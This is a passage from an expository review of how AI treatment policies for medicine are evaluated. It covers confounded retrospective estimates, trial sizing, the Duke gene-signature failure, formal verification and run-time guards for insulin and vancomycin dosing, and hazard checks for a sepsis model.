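Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, shows how convincing such a distortion can look. The study used a Korean registry of 129,033 stroke patients from 20 hospitals, and the main analysis covered 44,894 patients treated after a 2018 change in national guidelines. The policies chose among six options for preventing further clots, some of which included a statin, first in the acute phase and again at discharge. The main outcome was disability after three months, measured on the modified Rankin scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

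The effective sample size was 0.21% of the number of patients, so Rhee used a fitted value model instead of weights. The model estimated a gain of 0.0069 from the learned policy (p = 0.048). After Rhee added a penalty for patients who got worse within 72 hours, the gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). One point on the disability scale equals 0.167, so the larger gain was only about 0.06 of a point, but many readers would have accepted it as a real improvement.

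Rhee then trained a separate model to predict each patient's disability from information that didn't include treatment, such as the severity of the stroke on arrival. The diagnostic test was to subtract this prediction from the actual outcome and repeat the analysis. A patient's condition on arrival is the same whichever policy treats them, so subtracting the prediction should lower both policies' scores by the same amount. If the difference between the scores changes by more than chance would explain, the value model has not properly separated the effect of treatment from how ill the patients already were.

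Rhee did this for the three-month outcome, for early worsening, and for both together. The figure marked "about" is calculated from the study's averages, and the others are as reported.

| Estimated gain over doctors | Early worsening, unadjusted | Early worsening, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| **Three-month disability, unadjusted** | +0.0101 | about +0.006 |
| **Three-month disability, adjusted** | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

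Adjusting the three-month outcome alone turned the gain into a loss. With both adjustments, the remaining gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.291). In 35,744 patients with results after one year, the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

The original p-values probably overstated the evidence, because they treated 15 runs on overlapping sets of patients as independent. The adjustment may have removed some real benefit, although Rhee estimates that it removed no more than 27% of it. The study doesn't rule out that learned policies can improve stroke care, because more than 80% of the patients with an irregular heartbeat were already on anticoagulants, as guidelines recommend, which left little room to improve.

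Another of Rhee's results applies to any value model. Reinforcement learning estimates how good each treatment is, and some researchers have used those same estimates to grade the finished policy. Over about 450 training runs, this gave values 5 to 131 times larger than a separately fitted model did.

### Allowing for what nobody recorded

The stroke study's confounder was in the records, so Rhee could adjust for it. But doctors also act on things nobody writes down, such as a patient's colour or a conversation with the family. They may stop a vasopressor because a patient is dying and not record the reason. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry*, a paper from the AMIA session *Code Red on the Range* (2026), argues that standard scores, including fitted Q evaluation, can't detect a policy that has learned to copy such decisions.

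Sensitivity analysis estimates how much an unrecorded factor could matter. Researchers assume a limit on its influence and calculate the range of policy values consistent with the records. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests trusting the estimate if the range is narrow and collecting better data if it is wide. The limit is hard to choose because researchers can't tell from the records how strong an unrecorded factor is.

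Researchers often express the limit as a number, Γ (gamma). Two patients with identical records may differ in their odds of getting a treatment by at most a factor of Γ. If one has a 50% chance of receiving a vasopressor, a Γ of 1.5 allows the other a chance of up to 60%, and a Γ of 5 allows up to 83%.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes applications to sepsis care and to a trial with autistic children. When an unrecorded factor could affect only one decision, the comparison between policies remained informative even with a Γ above 5. When it could affect every decision, that limit fell to about 1.5. This is because the effects multiply across decisions, the same problem that ruins the weights, so a factor of 1.5 at each of ten decisions compounds to about 58. A Γ of 1.5 corresponds to a gap as small as that between 50% and 60%, which seems quite likely in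 intensive care, where an experienced doctor can see much that isn't in the chart.

The E-value is a simpler measure of how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. The stroke policy's gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37. Rhee points out that the E-value concerns outside factors, while this problem came from recorded severity that was built into the outcome score. The value is also less impressive than it sounds, because Rhee calculated it with a non-standard formula that divides the gain by its standard error, so a tiny gain can have a huge E-value if the estimate is precise. A weak hidden factor would normally be enough to explain away a gain of 0.06 of a point.

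### What a good retrospective result justifies

Old records are most informative about policies that differ little from current practice. If clinicians follow a policy at 95% of decisions instead of 60%, the treatment of about 60% of patients, or some 2,300 of 3,855, will match it at all ten decisions. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that the approach will be most reliable for refining existing treatments and less reliable for discovering new ones.

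Refinements may not achieve much, however. Park and colleagues trained 81 models on records from 33,779 intensive care patients to predict how the severity of illness would change over the next 6 to 18 hours. Giving the models the actual doses barely improved their predictions, and shuffling the doses between patients made the predictions only slightly worse. Perhaps the models failed to learn what the doses do. But giving somewhat more or less of each drug may also make little difference within the range doctors normally use. In that case, the policies that we can test well on past records would offer only small benefits.

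A good retrospective result justifies a prospective test of the policy if the effective sample size is reasonable, random doses do poorly in the same retrospective evaluation, and the gain survives adjustment for how ill the patients were. Komorowski and colleagues wanted a prospective test before any clinical use of the AI Clinician. The retrospective result doesn't justify using the policy to treat patients without such a test, or announcing how many lives it would save.

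Retrospective work can also help researchers decide which patients to enrol in a trial. In the stroke registry, the estimated effect of treatment was 4.6 times as large for severe strokes as for mild ones. Rhee presents this as a hypothesis and suggests analysing trial patients separately by severity.

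## Randomised trials and independent replication

A treatment policy that does well on old records still has to work on new patients, whose data may arrive late or incomplete and whose doctors may ignore the advice. Researchers usually test this in stages, starting with one where the software can't affect anyone's care.

### Silent running

In silent running, also known as shadow mode, the software receives live data from current patients and produces recommendations that clinicians don't see. *The silent trial* (Kwong and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this kind on a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. The model's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random infant with a blockage above a random infant without one. It fell from 0.90 to 0.50 in silent running, which is no better than chance. The new infants differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and the format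 of the images had changed. After the researchers corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

Kwong and colleagues could find out later which infants had a blockage. Silent running establishes less about a treatment policy because, as with old records, nobody sees how patients would have fared on the software's plan. By the next decision, the patient's condition also reflects the doctor's choice, so the software is never tested on the situations its own advice would create. Zhao warns that a policy may transfer well to a new hospital at first, then become unreliable once its decisions start to change the patients it is used on.

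Silent running can still show whether the data arrive on time, how much is missing and how often patients fall outside the group the model was built for. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) recommends checking all of these after developers have stopped changing the model. But there is no formal guidance on how to run such a test, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), so a test described as silent may not be thorough. Next, a few clinicians see the model's advice and researchers study how they use it, before a randomised trial begins.

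### What a randomised trial estimates

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients at random to treatment under the new policy or to a comparison group. The two groups therefore tend to be equally ill at the start, even in ways that nobody recorded. No analysis of old records can guarantee this.

Researchers can randomise patients or clinicians. If they randomise patients, a doctor may apply what they learn from the advice on one patient to another in the comparison group, which makes the advice look less useful than it is. Randomising clinicians, as in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, mostly avoids this. But patients who share a clinician tend to have similar results, so each patient adds less information.

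A randomised trial measures the average effect for the patients enrolled, with one version of the software, in one setting, compared with one alternative. The setting includes the clinicians who receive the software's advice. They may accept, change, delay or ignore it, and Zhao points out that the trial then tests the software and the clinicians' decisions together. If clinicians disregard most of the advice, a disappointing result doesn't show that the advice was bad.

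### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose treatment fails in a share *p*₁ of patients now and would fail in a share *p*₂ under the new policy. The number of patients needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the policies are equally good. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. In the Kenyan trial, treatment failed for about 2.0% of patients without the AI. To detect a fall to 1.5%, which would prevent a quarter of the failures:

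- (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85
- 0.020 × 0.980 + 0.015 × 0.985 = 0.034375
- (0.020 − 0.015)² = 0.000025
- *n* = 7.85 × 0.034375 ÷ 0.000025, or about 10,800

That is more than twice the size of the groups in the Kenyan trial, and it assumes that researchers randomise individual patients. If they randomise clinicians instead, they must multiply the group size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of patients per clinician and ρ, from 0 to 1, measures how similar the results of one clinician's patients are. With 90 patients per clinician and a ρ of only 0.01, each group needs about 20,400 patients.

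The difference between the two rates is squared, so small effects and rare events are very expensive to detect.

| Change to detect (80% power) | Patients per group, before clustering |
|---|---|
| Failures fall from 20% to 15% | 900 |
| Failures fall from 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 |
| Failures fall from 2.0% to 1.75% | 46,200 |
| A harm rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| A harm rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

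A trial large enough to prove a benefit can easily miss a doubling of a rare, fatal side effect. With 10,800 patients per group, a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 would occur about once in one group and, if the policy doubled the risk, about twice in the other, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

Small subgroups have the same problem. If 5% of patients have a kidney disorder, the trial would include 540 of them per group, and treatment would fail for about 11 of the 540 treated without the new policy. The policy would have to prevent roughly nine in ten of these failures for the trial to detect the benefit reliably. To detect a one-quarter reduction in failures among these patients, the trial would have to enrol 216,000 people per group or recruit only people with the disorder.

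### Trials of insulin advice

Trials of insulin dosing can be much smaller, because a glucose sensor gives continuous measurements for every patient instead of a rare yes-or-no event. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* summarises an early example, a 2020 trial by Nimri and colleagues. The trial assigned 108 people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes, all using insulin pumps, to six months of dose adjustments guided by either an AI system or physicians. The AI was *non-inferior*, meaning the trial ruled out that it was worse than the physicians by more than a margin set in advance. According to the summary, the researchers didn't fully disclose the algorithm. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a review that reports 122 participants for the same trial, also describes a three-month trial of a different advice system in 80 people,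 which found no significant improvement.

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared insulin dosing by an AI system and by senior doctors in 149 patients with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes at three Shanghai hospitals. For five days, half of the patients received doses that the software recommended and a doctor confirmed on the morning round. Three doctors with more than ten years' experience in endocrinology set the doses for the rest. Sensors recorded glucose throughout, but the patients couldn't see the readings and the doctors didn't use them in treatment decisions.

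Patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time in the target range, compared with 73.6% for the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points, entirely above the limit of −6 that the researchers had set beforehand. Doctors adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations, so the trial came close to testing the algorithm by itself. They may have accepted so many because the advice was good or because they deferred to it.

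Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, a dangerously low glucose level. But even if 4% of such patients would have an episode under the software's advice, there would be about a 5% chance that nobody in a group of 75 had one. The trial also excluded patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, for whom dosing may be hardest. Five days is also too short to learn anything about complications of diabetes.

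*A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* (2025) reports a longer trial, in which 84 adults with type 1 diabetes used either an adaptive system that updated its dose recommendations every week or a calculator that didn't adapt. They used these tools at home for 12 weeks. The outcome was HbA1c, a blood measure that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months. It fell from 8.6% in both groups to 8.1% with the adaptive system and 8.5% with the calculator. The estimated benefit was 0.40 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.75). Participants knew which tool they had, so those with the new system may have tried harder to control their glucose.

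These trials are better evidence than any retrospective estimate for sepsis, although they measured surrogate outcomes. Sepsis researchers can't copy the design as easily, because the outcome that matters most, death, is a yes-or-no event.

### Trials within one patient

Insulin treatments can also be compared in a single patient. The patient uses each of two treatments several times, in random order, and records the results of each period. Suppose she completes six pairs of weeks, each with one week on algorithm A and one on algorithm B. If the algorithms were equally good for her, the chance that the same one would do better in all six pairs is 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%. If A did better in all six, that would be fairly good evidence that it suits her better.

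Switching a patient between treatments to compare them requires a long-lasting and reasonably stable condition, a treatment that works and wears off quickly, and an outcome that can be measured in every period. A break between periods, called a washout, helps keep one treatment from affecting the results of the next. Sepsis doesn't meet these requirements, because the patient recovers or dies before anyone can switch back. A cancer vaccine doesn't either, because its effect on the immune system is meant to last.

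If an algorithm learns from a patient, and the patient keeps the insulin settings it chose, they will still benefit from what it learned during the comparison week, however long the break beforehand.

In a crossover trial, each participant may try each treatment only once. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026) includes a crossover trial of ABC4D, an adaptive calculator for insulin doses, with 12-week periods and a six-week washout. The trial found no benefit on average. Someone who did better with ABC4D might have responded to it or just had an easier 12 weeks, and finding out which would require switching repeatedly between treatments.

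### What people mean by replication

Researchers use "replication" for at least three checks. Rerunning the code on the original data shows whether it produces the published numbers. Repeating the analysis on new data shows whether the pattern exists in other patients. Repeating the trial with new patients and doctors shows whether the benefit was due to chance or depended on where the first trial took place.

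A result can pass one of these checks and fail another. If someone mislabelled the patients in a data file, rerunning the code will reproduce the same wrong answer. Even rerunning the code is often impossible. One survey of 18 gene-expression papers found 10 whose results nobody could have reproduced, even in principle, although the journal required researchers to deposit their raw data.

*Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) describes one of medicine's best-documented replication failures.

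### The gene signatures at Duke University

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University announced a way to choose chemotherapy based on the activity of a tumour's genes. For each drug, they compared laboratory cancer cells that were especially sensitive to it with cells that were especially resistant, and found the genes whose activity differed most. They then used these genes in a model to predict whether a patient's tumour would respond. A later paper suggested that the method could raise the response rate in a group of breast cancer patients from 44% to 70%.

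Baggerly and Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, examined the method because colleagues wanted to use it. The published descriptions were too incomplete to follow, so they worked backwards from the figures and data files. Most of the errors they found were simple:

- For several drugs, including pemetrexed, someone had swapped the labels "sensitive" and "resistant". A model with swapped labels would recommend the drug to the patients least likely to benefit.
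- The test data for doxorubicin contained 122 samples, but only 84 were distinct, and some appeared as both sensitive and resistant.
- The list of genes for cisplatin was off by one row, so it named the wrong genes.
- A figure for temozolomide was actually the figure for cisplatin.

After correcting for the row error, Baggerly and Coombes could reproduce 41 of the 45 entries on the cisplatin list. The other four included the DNA repair genes that the Duke team had cited as a biological reason to believe the model. Two of the four weren't on the chip that had produced the data. Citing the repair genes had made the model more convincing, although the model hadn't used them.

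When Baggerly and Coombes applied the method without the errors, it predicted no better than chance. They explain that such mistakes are hard to notice because a doctor may have a good sense of what a high value on a single test should mean, but has to trust that the code for a 50-gene signature works.

By then three clinical trials were using the signatures to choose patients' drugs. Duke suspended the trials in October 2009 and asked two outside statisticians to review the method. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), Baggerly sent Duke a new report that November showing that all the samples used to validate two of the tests were mislabelled. University leaders didn't pass it on to the reviewers for fear of biasing them. The reviewers, working with data from the Duke team, concluded that the approach was "viable and likely to succeed", although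 they couldn't find a description detailed enough to replicate the papers. Duke restarted the trials in February 2010.

The National Cancer Institute then requested the data and code for the cisplatin test and couldn't reproduce the results. A Duke statistician found the original laboratory measurements, which differed from those the institute had received. The test's predictions were associated with the altered measurements but not with the original ones. Duke suspended the trials again in July 2010, after they had enrolled 127 patients, and later ended them.

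In 2015 a federal investigation found that Potti had committed research misconduct. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) lists nine retracted papers, as well as altered data sets, including one in which he had reversed the recorded response of 24 of 133 patients. Potti neither admitted nor denied the findings.

A reviewer who relies on the developers' files can't detect this kind of problem. Someone independent has to trace a sample of the results back to the laboratory or the patient's chart. The Institute of Medicine also criticised the Duke team for testing models before locking them, which meant the team could still change them. For example, the team used different cut-offs for breast and ovarian tumours. A locked model and a complete script would have made the errors much easier to find before any patient enrolled.

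### Two warfarin trials that disagreed

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but too much of it causes bleeding, and the right dose varies widely between people. Doctors adjust it using the INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, and usually aim for a value between 2 and 3. Variants of two genes affect the dose a patient needs. In 2013, two randomised trials tested formulas that used these variants to set the first doses and reached opposite conclusions.

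In the European trial, EU-PACT, patients given gene-guided doses took a median of 21 days to reach the target range, compared with 29 days for the others, and spent more time within that range (Pirmohamed, Nicholson and colleagues, 2013, *A randomized trial of genotype-guided dosing of warfarin*). The American trial, COAG, found no difference (Kimmel, French and colleagues, 2013, *A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing*). The table adds GIFT, a later American trial in patients having a hip or knee replaced, using figures from the reviews *Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress* and *Warfarin*.

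| | EU-PACT (2013) | COAG (2013) | GIFT (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 455 | 1,015 | about 1,600 |
| Background | about 99% white | 27% Black | 91% white |
| Comparison group's dose | Fixed starting doses | Formula without genes | Formula without genes |
| Outcome | Time in target range, 12 weeks | Time in target range, 4 weeks | Major bleeding, clot, INR of 4 or more, or death |
| Result with genes | 67.4% | 45.2% | 10.8% |
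| Result without genes | 60.3% | 45.4% | 14.7% |

The trials' results differed partly because their comparison groups received different care. Gene-guided formulas also use non-genetic facts such as age and body size. EU-PACT compared such a formula with fixed doses, so the formula's benefit could have come from the genetic data, the non-genetic facts or both. COAG used the non-genetic facts to set doses in both groups, so it tested only what the genetic data added.

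The patients also differed. In COAG, gene-guided dosing reduced Black patients' time in range by 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 15.0) and increased it by 2.8 points for everyone else (−1.0 to 6.6). With 255 Black patients and 700 others, these effects almost exactly cancel:

(255 × −8.3 + 700 × 2.8) ÷ 955 = −0.2

An average of zero therefore hid possible harm to a quarter of the patients. Kimmel and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the groups could be due to chance, but they had planned the comparison in advance and expected a difference. The formula took race into account, but its gene variants matter mainly in white people, according to *Implementation of genotype-guided dosing of warfarin with point-of-care genetic testing*, a study in three British clinics.

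COAG's figures also suggest that if only 1% of its participants had been Black, the average benefit would have been about 2.7 points, still well below the 7.1 in EU-PACT. The remaining gap could come from the different comparison groups, the length of follow-up or chance. The trials also used different formulas. *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics* notes that EU-PACT started patients on a loading dose to reach the target sooner, while COAG started them on their predicted long-term dose.

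Both groups in GIFT used a dosing formula, so its results suggest that genetic information adds some benefit, at least for older and mostly white patients. But GIFT also tested patients for an additional gene variant and used the genetic results to guide doses for 11 days instead of five. The three trials therefore tested different treatment policies, although all were called gene-guided dosing.

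### When the software changes

Ying and colleagues enrolled patients in 2021 and 2022 and published the results in 2025. Software can change several times in that time, and a trial of the old version is only indirect evidence about the new one. Regulators have rules about which updates need a new review. A hospital can also measure how much an update matters by comparing the plans both versions produce from the same patients' data.

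If each patient receives a single plan and the versions agree for 99% of patients, the update can change the outcome for at most 1%. In the worst case, bad plans for that 1% could erase a fall in failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, because that benefit is only half a percentage point. Agreement also declines over a series of decisions. If the versions agree on 99% of decisions and a hospital stay involves ten, only about 90% of patients would get the same advice throughout.

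When the plans differ more than this, researchers can run a new trial on just the patients whose plans differ between versions. Suppose these are 10% of patients, and the new version would reduce their failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%. A trial of these patients would need 10,800 per group, while a trial of everyone would need about 1.2 million, because the other 90% would receive the same plan either way and dilute the difference.

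COAG included a similar analysis. Its two formulas gave doses that differed by at least 1 milligram a day for 392 of the 955 patients analysed. Kimmel and colleagues had planned from the start to examine these patients separately, and found no benefit for them either. A hospital can compare two versions of an AI system this way only while it can still run the old one, which may be impossible if the supplier has withdrawn it.

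## Formal verification of parts of the system

Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. Formal verification can rule out some dangerous outputs without enrolling patients, because a mathematical proof covers every input that satisfies its assumptions. Researchers have used it to prove useful properties of insulin dosing, but a faulty sensor or an unusual patient can make the assumptions false.

### What a proof needs

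A proof starts from a model, a precise description of how the software and anything it acts on behave. It also needs a requirement and a list of assumptions, such as how far a sensor reading can be from the true value. The proof shows that the modelled system meets the requirement in every case the assumptions allow.

Some requirements involve much more biology than others. "Never deliver more than three units of insulin in an hour" is about the software's commands, so an engineer can prove it from the code. "Glucose never falls below 70 overnight" is about the patient, so the proof also needs equations for how the body responds to food and insulin. If the equations are wrong for a particular patient, the guarantee doesn't apply to her.

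Formal verification can't show on its own that a treatment plan is the best one for a particular patient, because that depends on what would have happened under the other plans. An engineer could write equations that predict the outcome of each plan and prove that one plan scores highest, but the proof would apply only to the equations. No measurement could confirm their predictions for the plans the patient didn't receive.

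### Proofs about insulin delivery

Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*, studied a simple controller that switches between five insulin rates as glucose crosses set thresholds. They wanted to prove that glucose would stay between 70 and 300 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) overnight, and between 70 and 180 in the last two hours. They assumed that:

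- the patient eats 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate at the start and nothing else for 12 hours
- glucose starts between 120 and 160
- every sensor reading is within 10 of the true value
- the patient's body follows a published set of equations, which leave out exercise

Chen and colleagues calculated a range that contained every state the patient could be in and updated it every five minutes, whereas a simulation follows one possible night at a time. Whenever the range included glucose levels on both sides of a threshold, the program followed both possibilities. The calculated range is slightly wider than the true one, so if it never goes below 70, glucose in the model can't either.

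With the first set of insulin rates, glucose never fell below 70, but the calculation couldn't exclude levels above 300. Glucose never reached 300 in simulations, so the higher levels may have come only from the widened range. A second set with mostly higher rates kept glucose between 70 and 300 all night. Neither set met the requirement for the last two hours. Chen and colleagues had designed the controller as a test problem for verification and didn't propose it for patients.

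Real controllers are more complicated. In *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control System*, Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues examined about 900 lines of software that was then in clinical trials. Their program ran the software on a simulated patient and searched for meals, insulin doses and sensor errors that would make it break one of ten requirements. They didn't try to prove that the software always met them.

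It found violations of eight. In one, the pump resumed background insulin while glucose was below 70, because sensor errors had distorted the software's forecast. Sensor error was the most important cause overall. The search could choose any error up to 20 mg/dL for each reading, including patterns that a real sensor might never produce, and the researchers couldn't say how likely the violations were in practice.

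One of the other two requirements is that the controller never adds extra insulin when glucose is at or below 80. The program ran 750 simulations with randomly chosen inputs and found no violations of this requirement. This is weaker than a proof, because by the usual 5% standard it rules out only a violation rate above about 0.4% of such runs.

All of this work depends on equations that describe how the patient's body responds. *A Data-Driven Approach to Artificial Pancreas Verification and Synthesis* (Kushner, Bortz and colleagues, 2018) derives these equations from patients' own data, which should make a result more relevant to those patients as long as their bodies keep responding in the same way.

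### A proof about a neural network

Neural networks are harder to verify than a controller with five settings. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues explain in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) that a network has no meaningful parts to reason about one by one, so they split the proof in two. The first part proves a property of the network's outputs, and the second proves that the whole system is safe if that property holds.

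*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies formal verification to the dosing of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. A network chooses a dose every 12 hours based on the current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It must never let the concentration exceed a limit, however long treatment lasts.

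First, an automated solver checks that, for every permitted combination of inputs, the current concentration plus the most that the new dose could add stays within the limit. A proof assistant, software that checks each step of a mathematical argument, then confirms that this is sufficient. By the time of each new dose, the earlier doses have passed their peak, so their contribution can only fall. The total therefore stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

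A network that gave almost no vancomycin would also pass, although its patients might die of their infections. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on simulated patients and didn't evaluate how well it treats anyone. Their equations also describe a drug taken by mouth, whereas hospitals give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The proof assistant accepts the solver's result without checking it, so a bug in the solver could invalidate the proof.

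From the second dose onwards, the published equations also leave out any vancomycin that was in the patient's blood before treatment, although they allow for it at the start. Suppose the limit is 20, the patient starts at 18, and 9 of that remains when the second dose is due (the numbers are invented). The theorem's total could stay below 20 while the real concentration came close to 29. The equations would be easy to fix, and in practice the network would presumably receive a measured concentration that includes the leftover drug. But the proof assistant can't detect the omission, because it checks only whether the theorem follows from the definitions.

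### Run-time guards

A proof about one version of a network may not hold for the next. A *run-time guard* avoids this problem because its limit applies whatever the opaque system proposes, so engineers need to verify only the guard, and only once.

Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) built GlucOS, a guard for insulin delivery. Every five minutes, a neural network and a simple formula each calculate an insulin rate. The formula uses only sensor readings and the insulin already given, while the network is designed to anticipate meals. GlucOS lets the network exceed the formula's total by up to three hours' worth of background insulin, the amount a person needs even without eating, and then limits the network's rate. If the network was wrong about a meal, the body's continuing glucose production should use up the extra insulin over the next three hours.

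The core dosing calculation takes 25 lines of code, compared with 1,192 in OpenAPS, an open-source insulin system. The team translated the critical code into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and found nine bugs. The core algorithms were correct, but code that seemed less important, such as the user settings, interacted with them in unintended ways. The team then copied the corrected code back by hand, line by line, so the proof covers the running software only if they copied it correctly.

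They tested the guard on 21 simulated patients by making the network give ten times its normal dose. Without the guard, glucose was below 70 the whole time, which would have killed a real patient. With it, glucose was between 70 and 180 for an average of 78% of the time, compared with 88% when the network gave normal doses.

The guard can also worsen the results of a good network. For simulated adults, it reduced time in range only from 93.5% to 92.9%. For adolescents, it reduced time in range from 85.2% to 82.4%, barely better than the 82.0% that the simple formula achieved alone. One person also used the full system for his own diabetes. During a week with the network, his glucose was in range 97.2% of the time and never below 70. For 27% of the time, GlucOS used the formula's rate instead of the network's. This result is encouraging but limited to one person and one week.

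A guard can work correctly and still let a patient come to harm. In an invented example, the sensor reads 180 mg/dL, the target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 50. The guard allows only enough insulin to bring the reading down to the target:

- total insulin needed: (180 − 110) ÷ 50 = 1.4 units
- still active from earlier doses: 0.9 units
- further dose allowed: 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5 units

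If the opaque system outputs a dose of three units, the guard cuts it to 0.5. With an accurate sensor, glucose then falls by 1.4 × 50 = 70, to the target of 110. If the sensor is wrong and true glucose is already 110, the same permitted dose lowers it to about 40, which can cause a seizure or loss of consciousness. A proof that the guard always follows its rule would still be valid, because the guard followed it in this case too.

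In this example, the patient's glucose ends up at the target minus the sensor's error. If engineers could assume that the sensor never reads more than 20 points too high, they could prove that the guard's doses never take glucose below 90. To tolerate an error of 70 without letting glucose fall below 70, the guard's target would have to be 140, and glucose in people with accurate sensors would be 30 points higher than necessary. Chen and colleagues note that no algorithm can, in general, tell a faulty reading from an accurate one.

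Venugopalan and colleagues assume that the sensor stays within its manufacturer's stated error and that the pump hardware works. They also added a check that stops insulin delivery if glucose is falling at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than the insulin should make it fall. For the person using the full GlucOS system, this condition held 9% of the time over 90 days, and exercise caused all the longer episodes in the week the researchers reviewed with him. The check wouldn't help in the example above, because a sensor that always reads 70 too high would show glucose falling from 180 to 110, as expected.

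Other guards are designed to predict danger. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight algorithms to stay within safety limits in simulated diabetes care. The resulting policies often broke those limits on simulated patients who weren't in the training set. Adding a guard that forecasts each patient's glucose increased the time glucose stayed in range by 13% to 14% for some of the strongest algorithms.

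But the forecasts come from another neural network, so it is much harder to prove anything about this guard. It also makes most risky doses less likely without forbidding them. When glucose is between 60 and 80, the researchers switch the forecasts off, because small errors in that range caused repeated unnecessary corrections. The policy therefore acts without the guard's forecasts near 70, the threshold for low glucose.

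### Recalculating the dose in radiotherapy

Radiotherapy departments check the radiation dose in computer-made plans with a method less rigorous than formal verification. Planning software works out how to aim the beams and how much radiation each part of the body will receive. A second program with its own algorithm then recalculates the dose, and a physicist investigates any large difference. *Monitor unit verification for Varian TrueBeam VMAT plans using Monte Carlo calculations* dates such checks to the 1950s. They are still worth doing, because an outside auditor of complex treatments found that most delivery errors involved the planning software's dose calculations.

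Recalculation can reveal that the planning software has the wrong model of the beam or of how tissue absorbs it. *Dosimetric evaluation in Helical TomoTherapy for lung SBRT* reports that recalculation has found errors due to small targets and uneven tissue that physical measurements missed. But it doesn't catch every such error. In *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation*, Wegener, Abu Rashed and colleagues (2023) tested 30 head and neck plans and 30 altered versions with deliberate errors in tissue density or the beam model. Neither recalculation nor physical measurement reliably detected all of the errors, even with alarm thresholds tuned for the purpose.

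Recalculation misses a wrongly outlined tumour or a wrong prescription, because the second program starts from the same outline and prescription. The two programs can agree on the dose even when it is the wrong dose for the patient or will be delivered to the wrong place. *AAPM medical physics practice guideline 13.a*, which covers treatment with radioactive sources placed inside the body, warns that commercial checking programs take their data from the planning system and typically can't find planning errors. It makes these calculations optional, partly because they aren't truly independent.

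People therefore have to look for the remaining errors. *Development and validation of a checklist* tested physicists and trainee doctors on automatically generated plans. The table shows how many noticed two kinds of error.

| Error in the plan | Reviewers | Without checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall dose too high or too low | Physicists | 25% | 75% |
| Dose to the target area doesn't match the prescription | Physicists | 50% | 100% |
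| Dose to the target area doesn't match the prescription | Trainee doctors | 0% | 17% |

A clinic can estimate from its own records how many errors get past its checks. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* describes a clinic where physicists found eight dose-calculation errors at a first check and two more at a second, over 2,358 chart checks. If each check catches the same share of the errors that reach it, that share is 75%, which implies that there were about 11 errors in total and that one reached a patient's treatment unnoticed. This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for both checkers to see. Second-opinion models have the same problem of shared errors.

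### Named hazards for the AI Clinician

No sepsis simulator is good enough to explore safety limits, and experts disagree about the right doses. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) therefore presents only part of a safety case for the AI Clinician, which recommends fluids and vasopressors. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clinical experts named four hazards, and the researchers counted how often each appeared in doctors' decisions and the software's recommendations across 984,269 recorded decision points.

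| Hazard | Decisions where it could arise | Doctors chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure, but no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure, but the maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid, but no fluid given | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid, but the maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

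Doctors made one of these choices 21,489 times and the original AI Clinician 20,079 times. The software did significantly better on every hazard except the third. The researchers then retrained it with a penalty for hazardous choices, and the number fell to 18,929, which is 12% below the doctors' total.

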